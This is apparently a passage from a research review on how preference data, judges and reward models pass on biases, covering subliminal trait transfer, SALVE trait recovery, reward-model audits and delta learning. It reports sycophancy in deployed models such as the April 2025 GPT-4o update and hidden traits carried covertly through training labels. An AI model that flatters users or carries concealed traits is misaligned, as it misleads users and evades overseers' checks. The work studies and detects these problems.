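In many pipelines, the policy writes the candidate responses and a judge only chooses among them. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the judge's labels alone can carry a trait. Qwen 2.5 7B, with no special instruction, wrote five continuations of each number list. The judge was a second copy of the model, told to love cats, lions or pandas.

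The researchers calculated how much the animal instruction raised the probability the judge gave to each list, without having the judge state a verdict. They labeled the list with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected. They trained one policy on these labels with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The table shows how often, over 50 questions, the first policy gave the target animal a higher probability than the second did. If the policies didn't differ, the figure would be about 50%.

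| How the judge chose | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| By internal probabilities | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| By verdict, judge told to love the animal | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| By verdict, judge trained to love the animal and told to | 2% | 84% | 62% |
| By verdict, judge trained to love the animal only | 0% | 58% | 70% |

With internal probabilities, the trait passed clearly for cats and lions but not for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues describe the labels as carrying one bit per comparison, the information in a single yes-or-no answer. This understates the judge's influence, because the judge also determined which two of the five lists formed the pair. There are 20 possible ordered pairs, so each choice can carry up to 4.3 bits.

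The other three rows are closer to ordinary practice, since the judge chose between two responses. The results were inconsistent, and for cats the preference moved the wrong way every time. The researchers conclude that the judge told only to love the animal did not transmit its preference through its verdicts, but a score of 0% is a consistent reversal, not a lack of difference. Each figure appears to compare only two trained policies, so chance differences between their training runs could affect all 50 answers.

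According to the paper's abstract, the trait also grows stronger over repeated rounds of training. But in a second round, the gap between the normal and reversed policies grew by 42–65% with supervised fine-tuning and shrank by 28–87% with DPO. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that hidden traits are amplified as planted keywords are.

### When a judge's scores train the policy

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained many pairs of policies to deal with chance differences. The policies in each pair started with the same parameters and prompts, but their judges had different favourite animals. Each policy wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and GRPO made higher-scoring lists more likely. Comparing the two policies cancelled out any change that both judges caused, such as learning the list format.

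The researchers created 48 settings by combining two small policies, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two because the starting policy wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the 48, the policy moved towards its judge's animal at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of these results could be expected to be false. In two of the settings, the researchers removed only the difference between the two judges' scores and the effect disappeared, which is good evidence that the scores carried the preference.

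The changes were small. In the 17 settings, the odds of one animal's name over the other's differed between paired policies by about 2% to 18%. In 12 settings, the researchers also checked the answers that the policies gave. The choice of animal changed in only two, and the evidence for those was weak after correction for the number of tests.

The judge's scores also reflected the animal's name more than any liking for the animal. With invented words, judges favoured strings that shared letters with the name of their animal. With numbers, each animal's name shifted the judge's preference towards larger or smaller numbers, and this shift usually remained when the instruction used "hate" instead of "love".

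Kim and Choi repeated the test with judges told to value rudeness, harshness or persuasiveness. Six of 12 settings showed a shift at the end of training, four towards the judge's disposition and two away from it. The policies' implied choices changed by at most one percentage point. These traits matter more than a favourite animal, but the judges didn't reliably pass them on, since the shifts went in both directions.

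The judge's score in this experiment was the probability it gave to the policy's text. Many judges write a grade instead, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. Because the results for verdicts were so mixed in Magistrali and colleagues' test, the 17 positive settings may be weak evidence about judges that write grades.

### From one model family to another

Whether hidden traits can pass between model families depends on what carries them. This matters because much generated preference data comes from models unrelated to the policy.

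| What carried the trait | Same model | Another family |
|---|---|---|
| One million number lists (Feng and colleagues) | Student named cats in 57–80% of answers | Student named cats in a few percent |
| Everyday answers without explicit mentions (Draganov and colleagues) | Passed | Passed |
| Selected preference pairs (Aden-Ali and colleagues; Hu and colleagues) | Passed | Passed |
| A judge's scores (Kim and Choi) | Detected in 17 of 48 settings | Not detected in any of 46 |

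Kim and Choi's explanation for the last row is that judges from the other family still scored lists differently depending on their animal, but favoured different lists from the ones that would have changed the policy. Larger judges, with eight billion parameters, also had no detectable effect, even when from the policy's own family. The experiment could have missed very small effects.

Words probably transfer traits between model families more easily than numbers do because different models learn similar associations with words. Any of them may associate "reverence" with Catholicism, while a slight preference for larger numbers may be linked to a trait in only one model. Aden-Ali and colleagues similarly expect selected pairs to work across families because different models represent the same text in similar ways.

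This makes a pipeline riskier when the generator, judge and policy are closely related models. UltraFeedback, which used 17 generators and written grades, seems less exposed than a pipeline in which one model writes the responses, a copy scores them by probability, and another copy learns from the result. *RewardBench 2* found that policies did better under PPO when the reward model shared their lineage, so avoiding closely related models could make the policy perform worse.

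Another limit on the evidence is that the models are small. Kim and Choi used policies with fewer than two billion parameters, and Magistrali and colleagues used one with about seven billion. But results from small models don't necessarily exaggerate the risk, since Cloud and colleagues found that number lists had stronger effects on GPT-4.1 than on small open models.

### A trait that nobody planted

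*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines a setting closer to ordinary training. It studies sycophancy, here the habit of agreeing with the user, in Olmo 3, whose developers used delta learning. The habit appeared during DPO, and six other methods that learn from both chosen and rejected responses produced at least as much of it. The researchers attribute the habit to the model that generated the data, although the pairs themselves seem neutral.

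Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect on sycophancy, though similar filtering worked well against other behaviours. The log-linear explanation would predict this if many pairs each contributed a little. But when the researchers used Aden-Ali and colleagues' method to select the most sycophantic delta-learning pairs, the resulting policies were not meaningfully more sycophantic, although the same selection worked on Tülu 2.5. Delta-learning pairs always set a strong model against a weak one, so they may differ too little from one another for selection to matter.

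The Olmo result matters more for generated dialogue than the owl experiments do, because developers already worry about flattery and nobody planted it as a test. The result also means that a dataset's visible content is a poor guide to whether the dataset is safe to use.

### Recovering a hidden trait from the data

The statistical pattern that passes on a trait can also reveal it. Hu and colleagues reasoned that if a system prompt shaped a dataset, no other prompt should make the data more probable. Their method, SALVE, therefore searches for the prompt that best explains the data:

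1. Keep the model's parameters fixed and adjust a "soft prompt", a block of numbers that takes the place of a written system prompt, until the model predicts the data as well as possible.
2. Ask the same model to put the soft prompt into words.
3. Build up the written version sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best explain the data.

On number lists for four animals, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. An earlier method that also used soft prompts got 17 right. Seven other methods never named the right animal and mostly returned generic instructions or gibberish.

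The researchers then tested preference data, selecting 25,000 pairs from Tülu 2.5 to promote either sycophancy or hostility to humans, and ran SALVE three times with each of five models. For almost every model, at least one recovered prompt let a separate model guess the trait. Randomly chosen pairs almost always produced generic prompts. One prompt recovered from the sycophancy data included a promise to "only compliment you" but also a warning about being judgmental about carbs, so an auditor has to separate evidence of the trait from invented details.

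SALVE, unlike a count of bold text, doesn't require the developer to know which trait to look for. But it needs access to a model's internal workings, and a single prompt may describe only the strongest influence on a dataset. Hu and colleagues tested it only on data they had built to carry a trait. Generated dialogue may contain several weaker habits from different models, and SALVE might miss most of them.

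A positive result also doesn't mean that training will pass on the trait. SALVE recovered the animal from lists that barely changed the preferences of Llama students. When the researchers trained those students differently, the same kind of data did change their preferences. A developer who checks a dataset with one model and one set of training settings therefore can't assume that another team that downloads it will get the same result.

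## Audits of trained reward models

In an audit, researchers take a trained reward model that nobody deliberately biased, look for features it scores too highly, and try to trace each one to the generator, the labellers or the model's starting weights. The features are fairly easy to find, but tracing them usually requires a second reward model that differs from the first in only one respect, which few audits have.

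### Five habits of style

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features common in model-written text: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They audited three commercial language models acting as judges and four reward models built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of various sizes. All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork v0.2.

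For each feature, the researchers made a matched pair of answers to each of 100 questions. A language model first rewrote an ordinary answer to exaggerate the feature. For sycophancy, a plain answer about the benefits of exercise became one that opened with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Because rewriting can also change an answer in unintended ways, the model then rewrote the exaggerated version back into a plain one. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any general effect of rewriting would cancel out.

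They report skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated answer, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from the majority vote of three people.

The reward models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. The higher rate for structure does not by itself show a worse bias, because people preferred structured answers about as often, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about one pair in seven. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs, so they matched human judgment no better than chance would.

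The sycophancy results show why both measures are needed. The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but in different pairs, so their choices differed from people's in roughly 40% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since each pair had only three votes. The commercial judges chose the flattering answer 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced human labellers with these judges would probably get labels that favour flattery more.

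### Back to the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

The 65.5% in the data and the 89.5% in the audit aren't comparable, so the rise doesn't show amplification. In ordinary data a list often loses because its content is worse, but in a matched pair the content is nearly the same, so even a slight preference for lists can decide the choice. Skew therefore measures how consistent a preference is, and is a poor measure of its size. For example, a reward model that could detect only structure would learn a score gap of $\ln(0.655/0.345)\approx0.64$ from these data, and it would then pick the list in every matched pair.

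The correlations are better evidence. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices in the matched pairs and at −0.12 with people's choices. The models rewarded features that people, on the whole, slightly disliked.

The training data partly explain these preferences, since they clearly favour structure and slightly favour jargon. But the reward models favoured vague answers much more than the people in the audit did, while the training labels roughly matched the people. The models' preference for vagueness must therefore have another source, such as the starting weights or another feature that vague answers tend to share.

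Even the preference for lists can't be attributed to human labellers. Skywork v0.2 combines HelpSteer2, which people rated, with collections such as OffsetBias and WildGuard, where language models did much of the writing and labelling, so the paper is only partly right to describe the chosen responses as human choices. As with the Chatbot Arena votes, the chosen responses may also contain more lists simply because better generators use more of them.

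### Training on counterexamples

To weaken the biases, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response showed a given feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response to add the feature, and the original chosen response was still labeled as preferred. In the bread example, GPT-4o would add a compliment to the answer that wrongly blames the flour, and that answer would still be labeled as rejected. The keyword data of Hahm and colleagues contained almost no such pairs.

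After fine-tuning on these pairs and some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1, while for length it fell by only 3.4 points.

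Further training against structure and sycophancy raised miscalibration from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The training overcorrected because the reward models had already matched people's liking for structure and had rewarded flattery slightly less than people did. This is a drawback for structure, but whether it is one for sycophancy depends on the goal, since a developer may want a reward model that rewards flattery less than people do.

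Some widely used reward models already overcorrect for length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer (averaging 171 words) and a padded correct answer (averaging 477). An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, favoured the concise ones and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

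*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores and tests them by altering the responses. Unlike counterexamples, this method does not require a developer to name the feature first. From 50 pairs scored by a Mistral-based reward model, it identified six suspect preferences, including those for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data built from these preferences improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability.

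Neither remedy identifies a cause. Fine-tuning can weaken a preference whether it came from the labels or was there before training began.

### Human writing against model writing

More broadly, reward models may favour machine-written text as such. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) noticed in *ReMoDetect* that reward models tend to score text from assistants such as GPT-4 higher than human writing. They argue that developers train assistants to maximize predicted human preference, so the assistants end up scoring higher than people do.

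Lee and colleagues first used a small OpenAssistant reward model with no extra training. They measured its performance by AUROC, here the chance that a random model-written text scores higher than a random human one, with 50% meaning no separation. The AUROC was 92.8% for stories generated by GPT-4 and 79.0% averaged over stories, news and biomedical text. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of human texts, the reward model would have flagged just 16.7% of GPT-4's. Separation was weaker for biomedical text, where experts had written the human texts, than for stories and essays.

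The researchers then trained the reward model to be a detector. It learned to score ChatGPT's answers highest, human answers partly rephrased by Llama 3 lower, and the original human answers to the same questions lowest. To prevent overfitting, they also kept its scores on some of its original training data close to their previous values. The average AUROC for GPT-4 rose to 97.9%, and the share caught at the 1% threshold rose to 77.0%. These later figures show how recognizable the text is, but they are not evidence of what ordinary reward models prefer, because this one had been trained to prefer machine text.

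The original observation has held up only in part. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, tested the same OpenAssistant model on a wider benchmark, along with two newer reward models known as GRMs. They also tried an "implicit reward", which needs no reward model:

$$r(y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{instruct}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

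Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability a raw language model gives to the text $y$, and $\pi_{\text{instruct}}(y)$ is the probability it gives $y$ after its developers have trained it to be an assistant.

| Scoring method | AUROC across subject areas | AUROC across generators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant reward model | 73.1% | 70.4% |
| GRM built on Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% | 50.6% |
| GRM built on Llama 3.2 3B | 45.5% | 46.2% |
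| Implicit reward, Gemma 2 2B | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| Implicit reward, Llama 3.2 1B | 98.0% | 97.2% |

The newer reward models barely separated human from machine-written text, and the Llama-based one slightly favoured the human writing. Training a reward model therefore does not inevitably produce a general preference for machine-written text. The implicit reward separated the two very well, but it measures how much assistant training has raised a text's probability, which is closer to familiarity than to quality.

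### Quality or familiarity

Machine-written text might deserve a high score. Lee and colleagues' comparison can't show whether it does, because many of the human texts were stories or articles not written as assistant replies, and no one judged which text in a comparison was better.

In an experiment that included human judgments, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five language models write descriptions of products, research papers and films. Each model then chose between a machine-written description and a human one. Żatuchin reanalysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026). Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77–95% of trials, while people did so in 36%. If people's choices are the standard of quality, quality can't explain the models' preference.

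Żatuchin also tested whether each model had an additional preference for its own text. The estimate was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, and the test would have detected a five-point effect 97% of the time. The models apparently share a preference for machine-written prose. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the result bears on his business, but anyone can recalculate the figures from the original public counts.

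Laurito and colleagues' result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that some judges favour models trained on the judges' output. Li and colleagues' judges compared two machine-written answers, where a slight resemblance to the judge's own output can decide the result. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, one of the two texts was always written by a human.

Other work that Żatuchin reviews supports both explanations. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Another team reduced judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in one style. But a third study found that, on tasks with checkable answers, most of strong judges' preference for their own answers was justified because those answers were correct.

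All these studies used language models as judges. Fein and colleagues looked for a similar effect in reward models, using 4,800 responses that 24 models had written to WildChat prompts. For each of ten language models, they measured how much higher a probability it assigned to each response than the other nine typically did, and correlated this difference with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. Closeness to one model's style was therefore associated with about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and up to 16% in the strongest cases.

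Differences in quality could still explain part of that association, since the responses weren't matched and some model families may write better answers. Familiarity probably raises some scores, but these results can't show by how much.

### Values in the starting weights

Among the biases of reward models, value biases have been traced most clearly to their source. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scoring every entry in a model's vocabulary as a possible answer. In earlier work, variations of "Love" had scored highest with a Gemma-based reward model, and variations of "Freedom" had scored highest with a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data.

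To measure the difference, the researchers used a list of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Across 27 positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for 27 questions about the worst thing, so the scores seem to reflect what the words mean and not just how common they are.

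The language models that these reward models were built on already had the same bias. Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words, both before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork v0.2, the gap between the two models narrowed early, then stabilized about a third of the way through training without closing. With a second dataset, they tried 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. More data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove it. The choice of dataset made little difference.

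Because only the starting model changed, the gap can't come from the generators or the labellers. The gap doesn't show which reward model is closer to the labellers' values, and both could differ from them. The comparison also uses one-word answers, so it is weak evidence of how much a policy's longer replies would differ.

A developer shouldn't treat 100,000 pairs as a safe amount. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that many. Another team's reward models, built on Gemma and Llama, had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that team's training method is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues trained with LoRA, and updating every parameter might give a different figure. More data also can't help with a value on which the candidate responses never differ.

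### Whose opinions fit the scores

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models' scores with the opinions of real groups. One test used 493 Pew Research survey questions, with answers from 60 groups of respondents. Elle had each reward model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the percentage of each group that chose each answer.

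How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. Scores for all participants in the PRISM study ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worse.

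The shared ranking could mean that the reward models learned the same opinions from similar labels or pretraining text, or only that their scores barely differ between answers. The scale of a reward model's scores is largely arbitrary, and a model whose scores barely differ will produce nearly equal percentages for every answer. These percentages will resemble any evenly divided group and fit badly with any group whose members mostly agree, regardless of the subject. The poor fit with more extreme political views is consistent with the second explanation. The seven models also differed in both starting weights and training data, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

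Elle also found social stereotypes in the scores, though different models favoured different ones. Adding a prompt that described the target group didn't reliably move a model towards that group's preferences.

### People who reward agreement

Sycophancy is the bias with the best evidence of a human source. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) estimates how well each of 23 features predicts the human choice in HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, but it conflicts with agreement whenever the user is wrong.

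That analysis doesn't distinguish agreeing with a mistaken user from agreeing with a correct one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounts for whether the user's claim was valid, using data from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. People's labels encourage agreement in some situations, but they don't train models to flatter users in general.

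Even so, a weak preference can matter once a developer trains a model to satisfy it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

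Automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model anyway. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which the model had been trained partly to win.

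This is strong evidence that users' ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but it doesn't isolate how much they contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't report removing the changes one at a time. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

### Assigning a cause

Fein and colleagues' audit partly separates causes. They chose questions that each reward model could otherwise get right, added a statement that the user believed a wrong answer, and measured how often the model preferred that answer.

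| Reward model | Starting model | Developer of the reward model | Sided with a mistaken user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | Qwen 3 8B | Skywork | 23.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Qwen 3 0.6B | Skywork | 43.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Allen Institute for AI | 58.3% |
| DeBERTa | DeBERTa v3 large | OpenAssistant | 63.3% |

The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, so the differences between them probably come from the starting model and its size. The two Llama models start from the same family and size but differ from each other much more, probably because of their preference data or training method. The comparison is rough because the developers' methods differ in several ways and each model was tested on a different set of questions.

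The same audit found a bias towards confident answers. All five reward models scored a confident wrong answer higher than the same answer with an admission of uncertainty, and adding such an admission to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. Labellers may like confidence, generators may hedge more when their answers are worse, or the starting models may already associate hedging with poor answers. This bias is harder to trace because all five models share it, which leaves no unaffected model for comparison.

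An auditor also has to make sure that the bias isn't a product of the test. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) audited 27 reward models and studied five closely. The model that showed the least gender bias on one test had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another. A highly ranked 70-billion-parameter model picked the morally acceptable action in 39.4% of pairs under one prompt and in 99.6% when the prompt was worded differently. An average can also hide biases in opposite directions. Leading models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but favoured those about gender and occupation, which brought their overall scores close to zero.

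Developers can trace causes more directly than outsiders because they can examine each reward signal separately, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's goblin habit. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, OpenAI also warned that later training can spread such a habit, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as preference data. An outsider who audited only the next model would find the habit in its scores or answers, but no evidence that it began in an earlier model's reward.

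A policy can still be biased even if an audit finds no bias in the reward model. In the keyword experiments, even reward models that mildly penalized the keyword made it more common when they selected responses, and an audit of the reward model alone would miss this increase.

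## Trials of mixing, filtering and rebalancing the sources

Pooling all the human and generated data is the simplest way to combine them, but it can do worse than using the best single dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets, then one on all of them together. The combined data gave an average score of 68.9 over seven benchmarks, while the best single dataset gave 69.4. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, which has human labels, and UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 labels, gave similar scores of 68.2 and 68.8.

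The reward models differ on individual tests in ways that their average scores don't show. The model trained on about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes was the best at predicting other Arena voters' choices. But it scored only 58.4 on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, compared with 71.8 for the model trained on UltraFeedback. Adding human labels to a mixture can therefore introduce a bias as well as dilute one.

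### Deciding which comparisons people label

A developer with 10,000 comparisons could send each one to a person or a model to label. This allows $2^{10{,}000}$ possible splits, too many to train a reward model on each and keep the best. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), the method in *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well a reward model would perform after training on each of a set of candidate mixtures, then uses these estimates to decide which comparisons go to people.

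Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* cites routing studies whose results suggest that mixing human and model labels can work better than using either alone. Miranda and colleagues tested reward models and best-of-N sampling, but left open whether the gains carry over to a policy trained with DPO or reinforcement learning.

The predictor is designed to raise the reward model's test score, so it does not protect against a bias that the test shares. If the test favours answers with lists, the predictor will tend to favour whichever labeller prefers them. Routing also changes only the labels. In the keyword experiments, people's labels favoured the keyword almost as strongly as GPT-4.1's did, so sending those comparisons to people would have helped very little.

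### Human-checked labels as a guide for models

The Skywork team wanted to clean 40 million public preference pairs, far too many for people to read. Language models had written the prompts or responses in over 99% of them.

In the first stage, language models described each pair: its topic, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer needed. Fewer than 20 trained annotators then checked a starting set of pairs. They could use search engines and chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves. Their labels formed the gold set. The team then repeated three steps eight times:

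1. Train a reward model on the silver labels, which come from language models, and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, find similar pairs in the unchecked pool. Take eight if the reward model chose wrongly, and fewer if it chose correctly, depending on its confidence.
3. Have several language models label the new pairs, using similar gold pairs as examples.

The second stage used no human labelling. The team trained another reward model on the gold pairs alone, then kept a public pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. About 26 million pairs remained.

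People checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the final dataset. The true share may be much lower, because the reported 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for nine months adds up to only about 100,000.

The team ran the first stage on the same pairs with and without human guidance. The small share of human guidance made a large difference to the average benchmark score after eight rounds.

| Training data | Average score |
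|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered by models alone, plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

Much of the benefit of "human" labelling came from written criteria and tools. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the starting reward model's score by 0.4 points. Adding the model-written descriptions increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search engines and chatbots, increased it to 3.2. Although annotators edited the criteria, models drafted them, so the models' preferences could have influenced the gold labels.

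People working without chatbots matched the gold labels more often than models working alone, and the gap was larger on subjective questions (76% against 63%) than on objective ones (81% against 75%). Models guided by gold examples did better than either, matching 84% of the labels on subjective questions and 93% on objective ones. However, the gold labels came from the same tool-assisted procedure, which probably favours methods that resemble it.

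The Skywork team also tested for bias on the part of RM-Bench where the wrong answer has the better style. The table compares these results with those on questions where both answers have similar style. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Reward model | Similar style | Wrong answer has better style |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 27B | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 78.0% | 54.8% |
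| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The largest new models are much less swayed by style than the older ones. The curated data can't fully explain this, because the smallest model was trained on the same 26 million pairs and still lost 23 points when style favoured the wrong answer. The test also doesn't separate the effect of human guidance from that of having far more data.

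This curation can't supply an answer that no generator wrote. It also works best where there is a right answer, since the annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and dropped pairs they couldn't decide. In early trials, the team found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as formatting, though it gives no figures. The disagreements that Community Alignment deliberately records could therefore cause problems for a single reward model.

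### Generators with fixed roles

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts the same and varied the source of the responses. They used DPO to train six models with seven or eight billion parameters on 10,000 safety-related prompts. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the answer the worst of five harmfulness grades. The table averages the results over the six models.

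| Chosen response | Rejected response | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The one people had chosen in the original dataset | The trained model's own | 56.5% |
| A larger model's | The trained model's own | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o's | The trained model's own | 53.8% |
| Best of six similar-sized models | Worst of the six | 28.3% |
| Original dataset, labelled by people | Original dataset, labelled by people | 25.7% |
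| Best of 11 models | Worst of the 11 | 22.2% |
| Best of the trained model's own | Worst of its own | 14.3% |

(Where the table says "best" and "worst", a reward model made the choice.)

General benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, because each model's average scores for knowledge and reasoning differed by only about two points between data sources.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor safety to a shortcut. When GPT-4o writes every chosen response and the trained model writes every rejected one, the trained model can fit the data by learning to tell the two models' responses apart, without learning anything about safety. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones with almost no overlap.

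The researchers couldn't find the feature responsible. In one of the settings with fixed roles, 51% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 49% when they matched the responses' lengths, 60% when they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they matched the responses' relevance. With only 100 requests, a difference of a few points could be chance.

The paper's title attributes the problem to the use of several models, but fixed roles seem to matter more. In the three worst settings, the policy's own response was always the rejected one, even when it was safe. When a reward model chose from a mixed pool instead, the rate of successful attacks fell by about half. The remaining advantage of a model's own responses is less certain. On a cruder measure, based on standard refusal phrases, attacks succeeded 54% of the time after training on a model's own responses and 36% of the time after training on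 the pool of 11.

Delta learning deliberately gives each generator a fixed role. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had a three-billion-parameter Qwen model write the chosen response to each of about 265,000 prompts and a 1.5-billion-parameter one write the rejected response. No person or judge labelled the pairs. They then used the pairs to train the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO, starting from the version before its preference training. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's own preference data, which used much larger generators and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

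The researchers then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results generally improved as the gap in quality between the two models' responses widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. Improving the chosen responses helped little once the model writing them was about as capable as the starting model. It did help below that level, which partly reconciles these results with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen responses matters most.

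The method can also greatly amplify a stylistic feature. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues took a small Llama model that used an average of 5.9 bold headings per response and trained it with DPO on pairs whose chosen response had three headings and whose rejected response had two. The trained model averaged 81.1 headings per response, with almost every word made into a heading.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings after training |
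|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards the three headings it was shown, while DPO pushed it in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, far past the number of headings in the chosen ones. When both responses had three headings, the model's use of headings barely changed. This is good evidence for balancing a known feature between chosen and rejected responses, though these pairs isolated the feature much more than ordinary data would.

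The average score for resisting jailbreaks also fell, from 90.1 to 74.7 after delta learning with the best Qwen pairing and to 79.1 after training on Tülu 3's data. Geng and colleagues suggest that the Qwen pairing lowered the score because its larger model, whose responses were treated as better, was easier to jailbreak than its smaller one. That can't be the full explanation, because training on responses from two Llama models still lowered the score to 82.0, even though the larger Llama was harder to jailbreak. The researchers also suspect the prompts, which all these datasets shared.

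### Writing a response to fit its label

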